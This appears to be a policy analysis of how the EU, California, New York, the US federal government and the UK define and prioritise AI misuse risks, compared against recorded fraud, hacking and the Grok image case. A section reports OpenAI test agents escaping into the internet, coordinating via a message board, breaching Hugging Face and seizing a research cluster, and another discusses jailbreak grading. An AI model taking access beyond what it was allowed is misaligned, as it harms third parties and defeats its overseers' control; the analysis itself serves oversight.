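BCLP's *The EU’s General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* explains that a signatory must send the AI Office a report on a model's risks and safeguards before putting the model on the market. The law firm adds that signatories must report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure within two days, and a serious cybersecurity breach within five.

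Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce the Act's obligations for these models. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself or appoint experts to do so, and require a company to reduce a risk. It can also restrict a model's sale, or withdraw or recall the model, though a recall would accomplish little for an open-weight model. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

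A company that hasn't signed the code must still comply with the Act and show by other means that it does. The Commission can therefore challenge a company's decision to leave a risk off its list, which no outsider can do with OpenAI's Preparedness Framework.

### California's and New York's definitions of catastrophe

The California Legislature's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), usually called SB 53, defines catastrophe by its size. It covers foreseeable and material risks that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage to or loss of property. The harm must arise from a single incident in which the model does at least one of these things:

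- gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carries out a cyberattack, murder, assault, extortion or theft with no meaningful human oversight
- evades the control of its developer or user

The California Assembly committee's analysis of the final bill shows that a risk has to meet both the numerical test and one of three other tests. The Future of Privacy Forum lists those three tests beside the casualty figure as if meeting any one of them were enough.

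The statute's list treats human misuse unevenly. It includes models that help a terrorist with a weapon, but it excludes models that help a human hacker, however much damage results, unless the model carries out the attack without meaningful supervision or evades control. A developer that followed only the statute would test for autonomous hacking and might neglect hacking in which a person directs the model and checks its work, though developers' own frameworks cover both.

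SB 53 also tests for marginal risk. It excludes information that is already public in substantially similar form from a source other than an AI model of the same broad type. A developer therefore can't excuse its model by pointing to a rival's, and successive releases can't gradually raise the baseline. The exclusion also narrows what counts as "expert-level" help. Some plans in Amazon's trial matched expert instruction, but the law wouldn't count that help if the information was already available from such a source.

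While the bill was before the legislature, a California Assembly analysis described a threshold of more than 100 people and mandatory audits from 2030, a date chosen to give the auditing industry time to grow. The final law has a lower threshold and no audit requirement. The lower threshold would make little difference for a pandemic, but it could matter for a chemical attack. The 1995 sarin attack on the Tokyo subway killed 13 people and severely injured around 50, close to the final threshold and far below the earlier one.

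California requires large developers to publish a framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, including the thresholds they use. Before releasing a new model, they must also publish a summary of their assessments. They have 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The state can fine a company up to $1 million per violation, including for breaking its own framework, but the law doesn't let it block a release on the grounds that the framework is weak.

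New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025. That version barred developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damages. The Future of Privacy Forum thought the bill's liability standard was narrower than California's because the harm had to be a "probable consequence" of the developer's activities. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill that December after legislators agreed to amend it to follow California's approach more closely. The agreed version gave companies 72 hours to report a safety incident and allowed fines of up to $3 million for repeat violations.

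### Federal guidance and classified hacking tests

NIST AI 800-1 is voluntary guidance from the U.S. AI Safety Institute, now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The second draft, from January 2025, recommends that developers anticipate how people might misuse a model, plan how to manage the risk, protect the model from theft, measure the risk, and check that it is under control before release. It also recommends that they watch for misuse after release and report what they find. The guidance does not prescribe a list of harms or a threshold. The second draft added more advice on chemical, biological and cyber risks and put more emphasis on marginal risk.

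In June 2026, the federal government took a narrower approach. President Trump's executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* set up a classified process for measuring how well AI models can hack. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), after consulting other officials, decides which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers can then choose to give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, and can work with officials to select those partners.

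The order also directs agencies to improve their own defences and to form a clearinghouse that coordinates the discovery and repair of software flaws. It combines testing with defences outside the model, which is sensible because hacking skills can help both attackers and defenders. The choice of priority is less convincing, because the order sets up a test only for hacking and doesn't mention biological weapons.

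A White House official said that agencies had completed the voluntary AI testing framework by its deadline and were discussing next steps (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*). But *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* (Wang, 2026) reported that the government hadn't disclosed the document, the test measures or when companies would begin using them. The framework was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

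Keeping the test questions secret makes sense, because a published question can end up in a model's training data and a detailed test could help attackers. Those reasons are much weaker for the general standard. OpenAI publishes its definition of Critical hacking ability without revealing its tests, and the NSA could presumably do the same.

The length of the access period also affects which tests are possible. According to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by a lobbying firm, a May draft allowed up to 90 days, and some industry officials pushed for 14. The UK AI Security Institute once spent two weeks just improving the software around one model, so a 14-day limit would have left little time for anything except ready-made tests. Even 30 days is too short for a human trial like the one on laboratory work, which had 39 sessions. Automated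 hacking tests fit the schedule much better, so the limit would make it harder for the government to add biology.

### The proposed hazard scale and the bills before Congress

*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) proposes that the government, rather than companies, define levels of danger. The document names no author and is a policy outline without legal force. Under its plan, NIST, the Department of Energy's national laboratories, and defence, intelligence and health agencies would write a common hazard scale for weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control. Each level would have required safeguards. Officials would test the levels against real incidents and publish them within six months.

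Federal examiners would work inside the companies that develop the most advanced models, with full access to facilities and models, and check that safeguards match each model's level. They would deal only with national security and stay out of content moderation and business decisions. The outline also proposes documented risk assessments and independent testing for AI in high-risk military and intelligence missions, with penalties for companies that knowingly conceal serious risks.

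The scale is modelled on the Department of Energy's categories for nuclear facilities and the biosafety levels for laboratories. The nuclear comparison is appealing but imperfect. The department classifies a facility largely by how much radioactive material it holds and how far the effects of an accident could spread. Inspectors can weigh that material, and its danger doesn't depend on software. An AI model's measured ability can rise sharply when somebody writes better software for it, as GPT-4 Turbo's did, so examiners would have to reassess its level after release. Testing the levels against real incidents is much easier for cyberattacks than for biological attacks, which are rare.

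OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind define their levels differently, so an outsider can't tell whether one company's "High" is more dangerous than another's. A common scale would fix this, and if the government defined the levels, a company also couldn't move a threshold just after its model had crossed it.

Several bills in Congress would give federal officials more power. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three of them, all of which would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. The FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards. The MONITOR Act requires approval before release, and the SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside companies and require models to meet government standards. Hashim and colleagues think MONITOR would in effect formalise what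 the Trump administration already does. That is hard to reconcile with the June order, which expressly avoids authorising mandatory licences, and suggests that participation may be less voluntary in practice than on paper.

### How the UK chooses what to study

Britain's AI Security Institute has no statutory power to stop a release. It chooses what to research and test, and ministers influence the choice. In February 2025, the government renamed it from the AI Safety Institute and said it would concentrate on serious risks with security implications, including chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. The government said the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. It also announced a criminal misuse team to work with the Home Office, the ministry responsible for policing.

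The institute ran its fraud study because the police already deal with fraud and the Home Office needs to know whether AI will make it worse. Most developers' severity filters would exclude fraud, but the institute can study crimes that wouldn't kill thousands of people.

However, priorities that depend on ministers can change when the government changes. The institute also relies on companies for early access to models, so it could find a serious problem and still have to persuade the developer to fix it.

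### Fraud and a biological weapon under each set of rules

Suppose a developer is about to release a model that meets every size threshold. Tests suggest it could run romance scams in 30 languages and give a novice substantial help with a biological weapon.

| Rules | Biological weapon | Mass fraud |
|---|---|---|
| EU Act and code | Company must assess it, keep the risk acceptable and report before release | Same duties, but only if the company finds that the risk is systemic or counts as harmful manipulation |
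| SB 53 | Company must assess it and publish its approach | Covered only if the model acts without meaningful oversight and one incident costs more than $1 billion |
| NIST guidance | Voluntary threat model and tests, with specific advice | Voluntary threat model and tests |
| Federal hacking tests | Outside their scope | Outside their scope, apart from any hacking ability |
| Proposed hazard scale | Government level and required safeguards | Outside the named risks |
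| UK institute | Voluntary testing | Voluntary testing and research on crime |

New York's amended RAISE Act is similar enough to California's SB 53 that a developer could probably use much the same assessment for both. Biological weapons are a priority almost everywhere, but whether fraud is a priority depends on details that would not matter to its victims.

SB 53 counts theft by false pretence as theft, so it doesn't explicitly exclude fraud. But the syndicates that Gressel and colleagues describe used models to polish and translate messages that workers then sent. Because a person supervised the crime, this use falls outside the definition even if the syndicate steals $5 billion. The supervision test might not exclude a model that ran every conversation alone, but a lawyer would then have to argue that thousands of separate thefts were a single incident because one model or campaign connected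 them. That argument might succeed, but a developer is unlikely to build an evaluation programme around it.

Fraud is more likely to count as a priority under the EU code. A company could classify a model that deceives huge numbers of people as a harmful manipulation risk, although the code's wording suggests political influence more than theft. Otherwise, fraud would have to qualify through the code's procedure for identifying other risks. It might, because it can spread at scale, a few offenders can reach many victims, and the damage to savings is often hard to reverse.

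The main obstacle to including fraud is that the risk must be specific to the most advanced capabilities. Squire's cheap scam conversations suggest that much of the work of fraud doesn't need an exceptional model. A company could reasonably conclude that scam messages don't meet this requirement. It would be harder to conclude this about a model that finds victims, opens accounts, talks to thousands of people at once and moves the money. The AI Office should therefore ask companies to assess the whole crime before they exclude fraud.

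The federal order deals with fraud mainly through prosecution. It tells the attorney general to prioritise enforcement of laws on identity fraud, computer crime and wire fraud where someone uses AI to break into a computer, or uses it during such a break-in to commit another crime. A romance scammer who never hacks anything isn't covered by this priority, though wire fraud is still illegal. (The scammer may also live in Myanmar, beyond the reach of American police.)

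No binding duty described here requires a government agency to test every new model for biological capabilities before release. The EU and California rely on the company's own assessment, though the Commission can check it, and the federal tests cover only hacking. If the company uses easy tests or fails to draw out what its model can do, the regulator may receive a complete report that reaches the wrong conclusion.

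### Lists, thresholds and open-ended searches

| Method | What it catches | What it misses | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed list | Known severe harms, including ones a company would rather not examine | New harms and common ones that the drafters left out | Cheap to follow and check, but slow to amend |
| Damage threshold | Single events above a stated size | Harm spread over many smaller events | Simple to state, but companies have to forecast rare events |
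| Open-ended search | Harms that nobody listed | Anything the company wrongly dismisses | Takes expert time and is hard for outsiders to check |

Damage thresholds look more precise than they are. A company can count casualties after an attack, but before release it has to judge whether a risk is "foreseeable and material", and SB 53 sets no minimum probability for that. A 1% chance of 10,000 deaths is 100 expected deaths, so it seems right to count it as material. At a one-in-a-million chance, the expected deaths fall to 0.01, and two honest companies could disagree about whether the risk is still material.

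California's casualty threshold must also be met in a single incident, so twenty attacks that each kill 40 people would not meet it, despite causing 800 deaths, while one attack that kills 51 would. Those 800 deaths surely warrant at least an assessment, even though there is some reason to treat a single large disaster as worse, since it can overwhelm hospitals and leaves no time to learn from the first case. As with developers' severity tests, a yearly total would help. Legislators could use it to trigger testing and keep the single-incident test for the strictest duties.

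A fixed list of risks is the best protection against a company that doesn't want to look for them. For example, OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion, but three months later the EU code required every signatory to assess harmful manipulation. OpenAI signed the code and later restored the category in its Frontier Governance Framework. A list can't cover harms that its drafters never considered, so the EU was right to add a search for other risks.

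An open-ended search for systemic risks will add paperwork but hardly any new priorities if the AI Office reads only the assessments that companies chose to carry out. A company can list 40 candidate risks, decide that 36 aren't systemic and present only the four it was already required to assess. The rejected candidates would then be the most useful part of its report, because the AI Office could compare them across companies and ask, for example, why one had assessed sexual images and another hadn't.

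### Objections from industry and safety groups

Meta refused to sign the EU code in July 2025, complaining that it created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the AI Act. The Act's list of duties is much shorter than the code. But a company can comply with the Act without signing the code, and a short statute that left "systemic risk" undefined in practice would hardly have reduced the uncertainty. The stronger complaint is that regulators tend to end up judging every company by a voluntary code. CSET described the safety chapter as a minimum standard of practice.

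American critics worry more about having many different rules. *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain* (Londono, 2026), written for the libertarian Cato Institute, examines Senator Maria Cantwell's AI framework and argues that a federal law would help only if it replaced state laws with a single set of rules. Londono calls a patchwork costly, confusing and self-defeating. By contrast, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and other groups argued in a September letter to the Senate that Congress shouldn't trade strong state laws for weaker federal ones. They want a federal minimum that states can exceed. None of the three bills that Hashim and colleagues compare would override stronger state laws.

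One good set of tests for biological weapons risks can serve the EU, California and New York, so the patchwork of rules is less burdensome than it sounds. The reporting rules are more burdensome because a company may have two days, five days, 72 hours or 15 days to report, depending on the jurisdiction and the incident. Congress could standardise the deadlines and forms while still letting states add harms such as fraud to the list.

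Safety groups mainly object that companies still set their own standards. The letter calls for independent audits and mandatory standards written by the government, and argues that voluntary transparency extends only as far as companies allow. In August, Tucker (2026) reported in *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* that some lawmakers had also called the administration's strategy "ad-hoc". The White House said in the June order that it won't stifle innovation with overly burdensome regulation.

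The administration has since moved towards audits without making them law. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that six companies signed a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" in September, a four-point plan for independent audits and stronger internal controls. Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that the companies are due to hire external auditors by 31 December 2026 and have January deadlines for control standards and board reviews. If they meet the December deadline, they will have auditors more than three years before California's abandoned requirement would have begun.

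However, an auditor needs a standard to audit against. If that standard is the company's own framework, the auditor can establish that the company ran the tests it promised, but not that it promised the right ones. A company could pass the audit without ever listing fraud as a harm. The safety groups are therefore right that audits should be combined with government standards, at least for choosing which harms to test for. The case for legislating detailed test methods is weaker, because a benchmark can become useless within a year.

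New laws also take time to apply. Hashim and colleagues point out that most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take effect only after 18 months, although the commerce secretary could order emergency halts almost immediately. If the length of hacking task that models can complete keeps doubling every eight months, it will grow almost fivefold in that time. A long preparation period is reasonable for a new regulator, but Congress could require companies much sooner to report which capabilities they test and which they have decided not to test.

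## Checking the ranking against misuse that has occurred

A company that tests its models for help with biological weapons but not with fraud is in effect forecasting where serious harm will come from. Anyone can later compare the forecast with events if the company wrote down in advance what would prove it wrong. For example, a company could replace "Phishing is a high priority", which no event could disprove, with "AI-assisted phishing will cost Americans more in 2027 than AI-assisted break-ins".

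A ranking without numbers still implies that, of any two misuses on it, the higher one will do more harm. A simple score is the share of pairs that turn out to be in the right order. Guessing would get about half of them right.

Estimates for rare harms are harder to check. If a misuse has a 1% chance of happening each year, there is a 93% chance that it won't happen in seven years, so seven years without it are hardly any evidence against the estimate. If the ranking implied a 30% chance each year, there would be only an 8% chance of seven years without it, so the estimate would probably be too high.

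### Who records misuse, and what they miss

| Source | What gets into it | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Developers' threat reports | Accounts that a company's investigators caught | Other companies' models, downloaded models, and requests that look innocent |
| Police and regulator counts | Crimes that victims or companies report | The part AI played, which victims often can't see |
| Incident databases | Mostly cases that reached the news | Common, private or embarrassing crimes |

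Developers' reports of misuse contain details that nobody else has. In November 2025, for example, Anthropic described a suspected Chinese state group that used Claude against about 30 organisations, with the model doing 80 to 90% of the work. Few of the intrusions succeeded. But a developer finds mainly what its investigators look for, and it chooses which cases to publish. Such reports also advertise the company's vigilance and the power of its model.

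Police counts cover far more victims but depend on how people describe what happened to them. Incident databases can show that a type of misuse exists but not reliably how common it is, because familiar kinds of misuse, such as cloned-voice scams, stop making the news. All three sources include only detected misuse, so an increase can mean more crime, better detection or more interest in AI.

### How much fraud and hacking is due to AI

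The FBI received 22,364 AI-related complaints in 2025, about 2% of its total, and the nearly $893 million in AI-enabled losses was about 5% of all losses from cyber-enabled fraud. These shares are almost certainly too low, because a victim may notice a cloned voice but cannot know that a model translated the scammer's messages. Every recent insider whom Gressel and colleagues interviewed used ChatGPT daily, so the true share of romance-baiting scams that involve AI could be close to 100%. Some errors probably inflate the shares, for instance if a complaint counts as AI-related because the scammer was selling a fake AI trading system.

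Even a perfect count of AI-assisted fraud would not measure how much fraud AI caused, since many of the scams would have happened anyway. The share of losses due to AI is roughly:

share due to AI = share of losses that involved AI × (1 − 1 ÷ how many times larger AI made them)

Suppose criminals used AI in 80% of fraud by value, and AI made those losses 25% larger than they would otherwise have been. AI would then account for 20% of those losses and 16% of all losses, or about $2.8 billion of the FBI's $17.7 billion. Both inputs are invented, but the example shows how the labelled losses could understate AI's effect several times over even if most of the fraud would have happened without it.

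Reports of hacking rose sharply in autumn 2026. CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026) describes a November report in which Britain's National Cyber Security Centre found "a marked rise" since September in attacks by people using AI agents. The attackers combined automated tools with cheap open models or with illicitly resold access to other models. The centre directly linked these attacks to AI, but described them as faster, cheaper and more persistent rather than new. It thought good security practice would prevent nearly all of those it had seen.

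Japan has figures for the rise in breach reports, but their link to AI is weaker. According to Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026), the country's privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches by unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October, compared with fewer than 200 a month in spring. The daily rate rose from fewer than seven to about 52. The article reports that AI is suspected in many of the breaches, but does not confirm it for each case. One break-in at a shared supplier can also produce reports from many of its customers, so attacks may have risen less than reports.

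The timing supports an AI explanation, because stronger open models had appeared that summer and experts had predicted the rise. In June, *'Act now'* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reported that the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, thought AI models specialised for cyberattacks were only months away. In late August, CBS News' *OpenAI, Anthropic, tech leaders warn of "limited window"* reported that more than 100 signatories of an open letter had warned that hospitals, technology firms and other companies could soon be at risk. Events that autumn matched the general direction of both warnings. But "could soon" gives no date or quantity, so the letter would have been hard to call wrong if nothing had happened.

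### The 2020 London ranking so far

About half of the 15 years that the UCL delegates considered in 2019 has now passed. Six of their crimes show where the ranking has done well and badly:

| Crime | Level of concern | Events to late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Audio or video impersonation | High | Common enough to appear in police figures, with some very large thefts |
| Tailored phishing | High | Cheap to automate and in wide use |
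| Driverless vehicles as weapons | High | No well-documented attack |
| Learning-based cyberattacks | Medium | AI agents carry out much of an intrusion; sharp rise in autumn 2026 |
| AI-assisted stalking | Low | Individual prosecutions, but no reliable count |
| Forgery | Low | Large quantities of AI music, some of it used for fraud |

The delegates were right about impersonation, though they expected it to work better against individuals than institutions. In early 2024, an employee at the Hong Kong office of Arup, a British engineering firm, paid out about $25 million after a video call with faked versions of senior colleagues. One theft doesn't show how common such thefts are, but it shows that institutions can be very profitable targets. The delegates also correctly predicted that AI would make it possible to tailor each phishing message while still sending large numbers of them.

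They underestimated cyberattacks most. They rated these harmful and profitable, and doubted only whether they were achievable, which was the score most likely to change as models improved. OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* reports that the company's models improved from 27% to 76% on a set of hacking challenges between August and November 2025. The consultancy Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) found that a leading model could carry out every stage of an attack on a real network by itself. It also cites reports that suspected Chinese groups used autonomous AI against several government organisations in an Asian country in August. Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) reports that all the Forum's members now treat advanced cyber threats as a key risk.

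Driverless vehicles look like the opposite mistake, a crime ranked too high. The delegates expected AI to spare terrorists the need to recruit drivers, but some attackers drive themselves, as in New Orleans on 1 January 2025, when a man killed 14 people with a rented pickup truck. A test for uplift, which the UCL criteria lacked, would probably have ranked this crime lower. It could still happen before 2034, particularly as more cities allow driverless taxis.

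Stalking and forgery both took forms that the delegates hadn't considered. A Massachusetts man who pleaded guilty to cyberstalking in 2025 had set up chatbots that posed as his victim and invited strangers to her home. He had one main victim, as the delegates assumed, but the chatbots could recruit any number of people to harass her. The delegates' idea of forgery included paintings that would have to fool an auction house. In 2024, American prosecutors charged a musician with collecting more than $10 million in royalties by having automated accounts play hundreds of thousands of AI-generated songs. This isn't quite forgery in the delegates' sense, since the money came from faking the listeners. Their low score for the harm from forgery still seems reasonable.

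The six crimes form 11 pairs in which one crime ranked in a higher group than the other. Judged by recorded losses and victims, six pairs are in the right order. Three are wrong, all because driverless vehicles ranked too high. The other two, which compare cyberattacks with impersonation and with phishing, can't be judged because nobody has a total for AI-enabled hacking. Six out of nine is better than guessing, but with so few crimes it doesn't prove much. This measure also gives more weight to crimes that leave a financial record, so it can't show whether the delegates were right to put stalking near the bottom.

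### The Grok images

In late December 2025, users of the social network X began asking Grok, the chatbot made by its sister company xAI, to alter photographs of women to show them in bikinis or less clothing. Grok posted many of the results publicly. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated in *Grok floods X with sexualized images of women and children* (2026) that Grok had produced about three million sexualised images in 11 days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children.

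The group extrapolated from a sample of 20,000 of the 4.6 million images that Grok produced in that time. The sample is large enough for the estimate of three million, but the figure for children is based on only about 100 sampled images, so chance alone could make it a fifth too high or too low. Three million is also not the number of victims, because some people appeared in many images, and others may have consented or may not have been real. But even if only one image in ten showed a real person who hadn't consented, that would be 300,000 images in under two weeks. The Telegram bot that Kapoor and colleagues cited as a warning in 2024 had made just over 100,000.

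X restricted the feature to paying customers on 9 January and announced five days later that Grok would no longer put real people in revealing clothing. By then, Indonesia had blocked Grok and the British regulator Ofcom had opened an investigation.

X and xAI could see the requests, the images and how far they spread, often in the same public conversation. Kapoor and colleagues had found a considerable marginal risk almost two years earlier, so neither poor detection nor a lack of warning explains this case. A developer that ranked misuses by deaths or by billions of dollars in losses would have put the images near the bottom, although a safeguard would have been cheap and would have blocked little of value.

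The UCL delegates would probably have done no better. They did not rank sexual images, and their reason for marking stalking down would have applied to such images too. That reasoning failed badly in Grok's case, because each user needed only a photograph and a sentence to abuse one or two people.

### A capability estimate that failed at OpenAI

The models that broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, were taking an OpenAI test of hacking ability. No person told them to attack the company, so this was not misuse. But the break-in tested OpenAI's estimate of what such a model could do with reduced safeguards, and that estimate matters just as much if a criminal gives the instructions.

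According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), most of the activity came from an internal research model comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI had several chances to notice the problem earlier:

| Date in 2026 | What the AI agents did | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| 26 May | Gained internet access they weren't supposed to have | An internal team saw cases of this, but their significance didn't reach the people who later led the response |
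| Late June | Used an improvised message board to help them move through the network | A monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June; staff let the test continue |
| 4–8 July | Caused an outage, then regained access after repairs | Rebuilt the affected service and restarted the tests |
| 11–13 July | Broke into Hugging Face | Didn't yet know that its own agents were responsible |
| 19–20 July | Gained control of an OpenAI research cluster | Investigated a new alert, began stopping the tests and traced the earlier break-in to its agents |

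Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports the June alert. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) adds that OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July as a customer worried about its own data, three days before discovering that it was the source of the breach. The alert that led OpenAI to stop the tests came 54 days after the first unintended internet access.

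Since late 2025, OpenAI had planned as though each new model might reach its High threshold for hacking, but it misjudged where safeguards were needed. Its framework required them during development only for a Critical model, and the company had rated Sol High. It concentrated its monitoring on the work it considered most dangerous, mainly internal use of its leading models and their largest training runs, and did not cover every run in which a model had tools. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) concludes that the guardrails the company uses in its public products, which it had not applied to these tests, would have recognised the activity as unsafe.

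The test scores were also misleading. The test had 898 tasks, and no OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of them. These 198 made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed on their message board, because stuck agents looked for answers elsewhere. Someone reading only the scores would have seen failures on the hardest tasks, while the same agents were breaking into a real company. The agents also shared discoveries across runs that OpenAI had meant to keep separate, so together they could do more than any one agent could in a test.

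OpenAI has since required its new monitoring for all reinforcement learning and all evaluations that involve tools, for models at Sol's level or above. That closes much of the gap, but a rule based on what a model can reach, such as the internet or shared servers, would depend less on the kind of estimate that failed. Dangerous-capability tests need such a rule more than most work, because testers weaken the safeguards to see what the model can do.

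### Grading safeguard failures after release

After a model is released, new evidence keeps arriving, much of it from people who find ways round its safeguards. Developers can't treat each discovery as an emergency, so they need a way to decide which to fix first. In November 2026, the Frontier Model Forum proposed a severity scale for these failures. Ferreira (2026) reports in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* that the scale grades them by how much capability an attacker gains, how wide the scope is, and how easily someone can use the method.

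The scale is modelled on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which scores software flaws from 0 to 10 so that companies can decide which to repair first. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* argues that any security problem that nobody can fully solve needs a standard way to describe severity, which the software industry took two decades to learn. The case grew stronger in 2026, when, according to AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, the US government shut down access to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 days after its launch because of an alleged failure that was narrow in scope. A shared scale wouldn't have settled whether the shutdown was justified, but the two sides could have argued about the same question.

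Anthropic had published a more detailed draft when it restored access to Fable 5. The draft has four axes: capability gain, breadth, ease of turning the method into an attack, and how easily an attacker could discover the method. The scores add up to one of five levels, from 0 (informational) to 4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. Reviewers can raise the level if the result seems too low for the danger, but they can't lower it. If the capability gain is zero, the level is zero regardless of the other scores.

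That last rule fixes the worst fault of adding scores, since a widely known method that gives attackers nothing new can't reach a high level. But a small capability gain can still outrank a large one. If every axis ran from 0 to 4, a method that scored 1 for capability gain and 4 on everything else would total 13, while one that scored 4 for capability gain and 1 on everything else would total 7. The second method might give a single skilled group an exceptionally dangerous ability, and reviewers would have to notice this and raise its level themselves.

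Capability gain depends on what else is available at the time. Anthropic gives the example of a model that reveals Log4Shell, a software flaw that became public in December 2021. Revealing it just before then would have been a serious failure. The same answer would score zero now because every scanner can find the flaw. Regrading stops developers from spending time on outdated dangers, though small increases in risk can still add up unnoticed.

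The pattern of grades is more useful for revising priorities than any single grade. If a developer ranked hacking lower because it trusted its safeguards, several severe failures in a few months are a reason to move hacking back up. If most reported failures give attackers little that other tools don't, the developer can put its effort elsewhere. The developer should also repeat the ranking when an open-weight model gains the same ability, when an outside defence improves or fails, or when police start to record a crime that the developer had considered unlikely.

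A scale for safeguard failures doesn't cover misuse that requires no such failure. X's users just asked Grok for the images, and romance scammers ask for translations that any model would provide. An open-weight model may have no working safeguard to get past. Anthropic's draft also covers only hacking and excludes ordinary fraud, the most common AI-enabled crime. As with software flaws, severity is different from risk, because a serious weakness that nobody uses does no harm. AI Frontiers adds that developers can dispute a reported failure's severity and set their own timetable for dealing with it, so a common grade won't by itself get the failure fixed.

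### What an absence of attacks can mean

In October 2026, the Belfer Center still treated the first major terrorist attack enabled by AI as a future event. The absence of such attacks might mean that few people attempt them, that safeguards stop them, or that they happen and nobody recognises AI's part in them. These explanations can produce the same record:

| Explanation | Attempts a year | Get past safeguards | Successes detected as AI-enabled | Actual successes | Expected on record |
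|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low risk | 2 | 50% | 50% | 1 | 0.5 |
| Good safeguards | 1,000 | 0.1% | 50% | 1 | 0.5 |
| Poor detection | 50 | 50% | 2% | 25 | 0.5 |

If the attacks are independent, each case has about a 61% chance of a year with no recorded attack, but the right responses differ greatly. In the first case, the developer could safely relax. In the second, relaxing would be disastrous, because letting through 10% of attempts instead of 0.1% would mean 100 successes a year. In the third, 25 attacks have already succeeded, and the developer needs better detection before it can rank anything.

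Telling these cases apart requires measuring each column separately. Counts of refused requests and closed accounts give a rough idea of attempts, at least on models that a company runs itself. Independent tests measure the safeguards, but not how many people are trying to get past them. For example, Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* publishes the chance that a single attempt to obtain help with chemical weapons gets past a model's protections. In November 2026 this was 1.4% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon.

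Detection is the hardest to measure. A developer can hire testers to imitate misuse without telling its monitoring team, then count how many of them the team catches. Police can take a random sample of solved frauds or break-ins and examine the offenders' devices for signs of AI use. This would be much better evidence than asking victims, though it leaves out offenders who are never caught.

Comparing two incomplete records can also give an estimate of how many cases both have missed, a method biologists use to count fish. Suppose a developer knows of 200 cases of AI-assisted fraud, the police know of 300, and 20 appear on both lists. The developer has caught 20 of the 300 police cases, or one in 15. If it has caught the same share of all cases, there are about 3,000 in total, and the two lists together contain 480 of them. The estimate will be too low if both tend to catch the same careless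 offenders. The method also requires the developer and the police to compare their cases, which they seldom do systematically.

Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli (2026), in *How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse*, report that a leading open-weight model gave a harmful answer to 44% of 1,849 requests for help with hacking. Every closed frontier model they tested stayed below 16%, and the best two were below 1%. If a harm still hasn't been observed years after an open model could and would help someone cause it, the safeguards on closed models can't be the main reason. The remaining explanations are obstacles outside the model, a lack of people who want to commit the crime, or a failure to notice it. With hacking, misuse followed quickly. The attackers in the British centre's November report were already using cheap open models.
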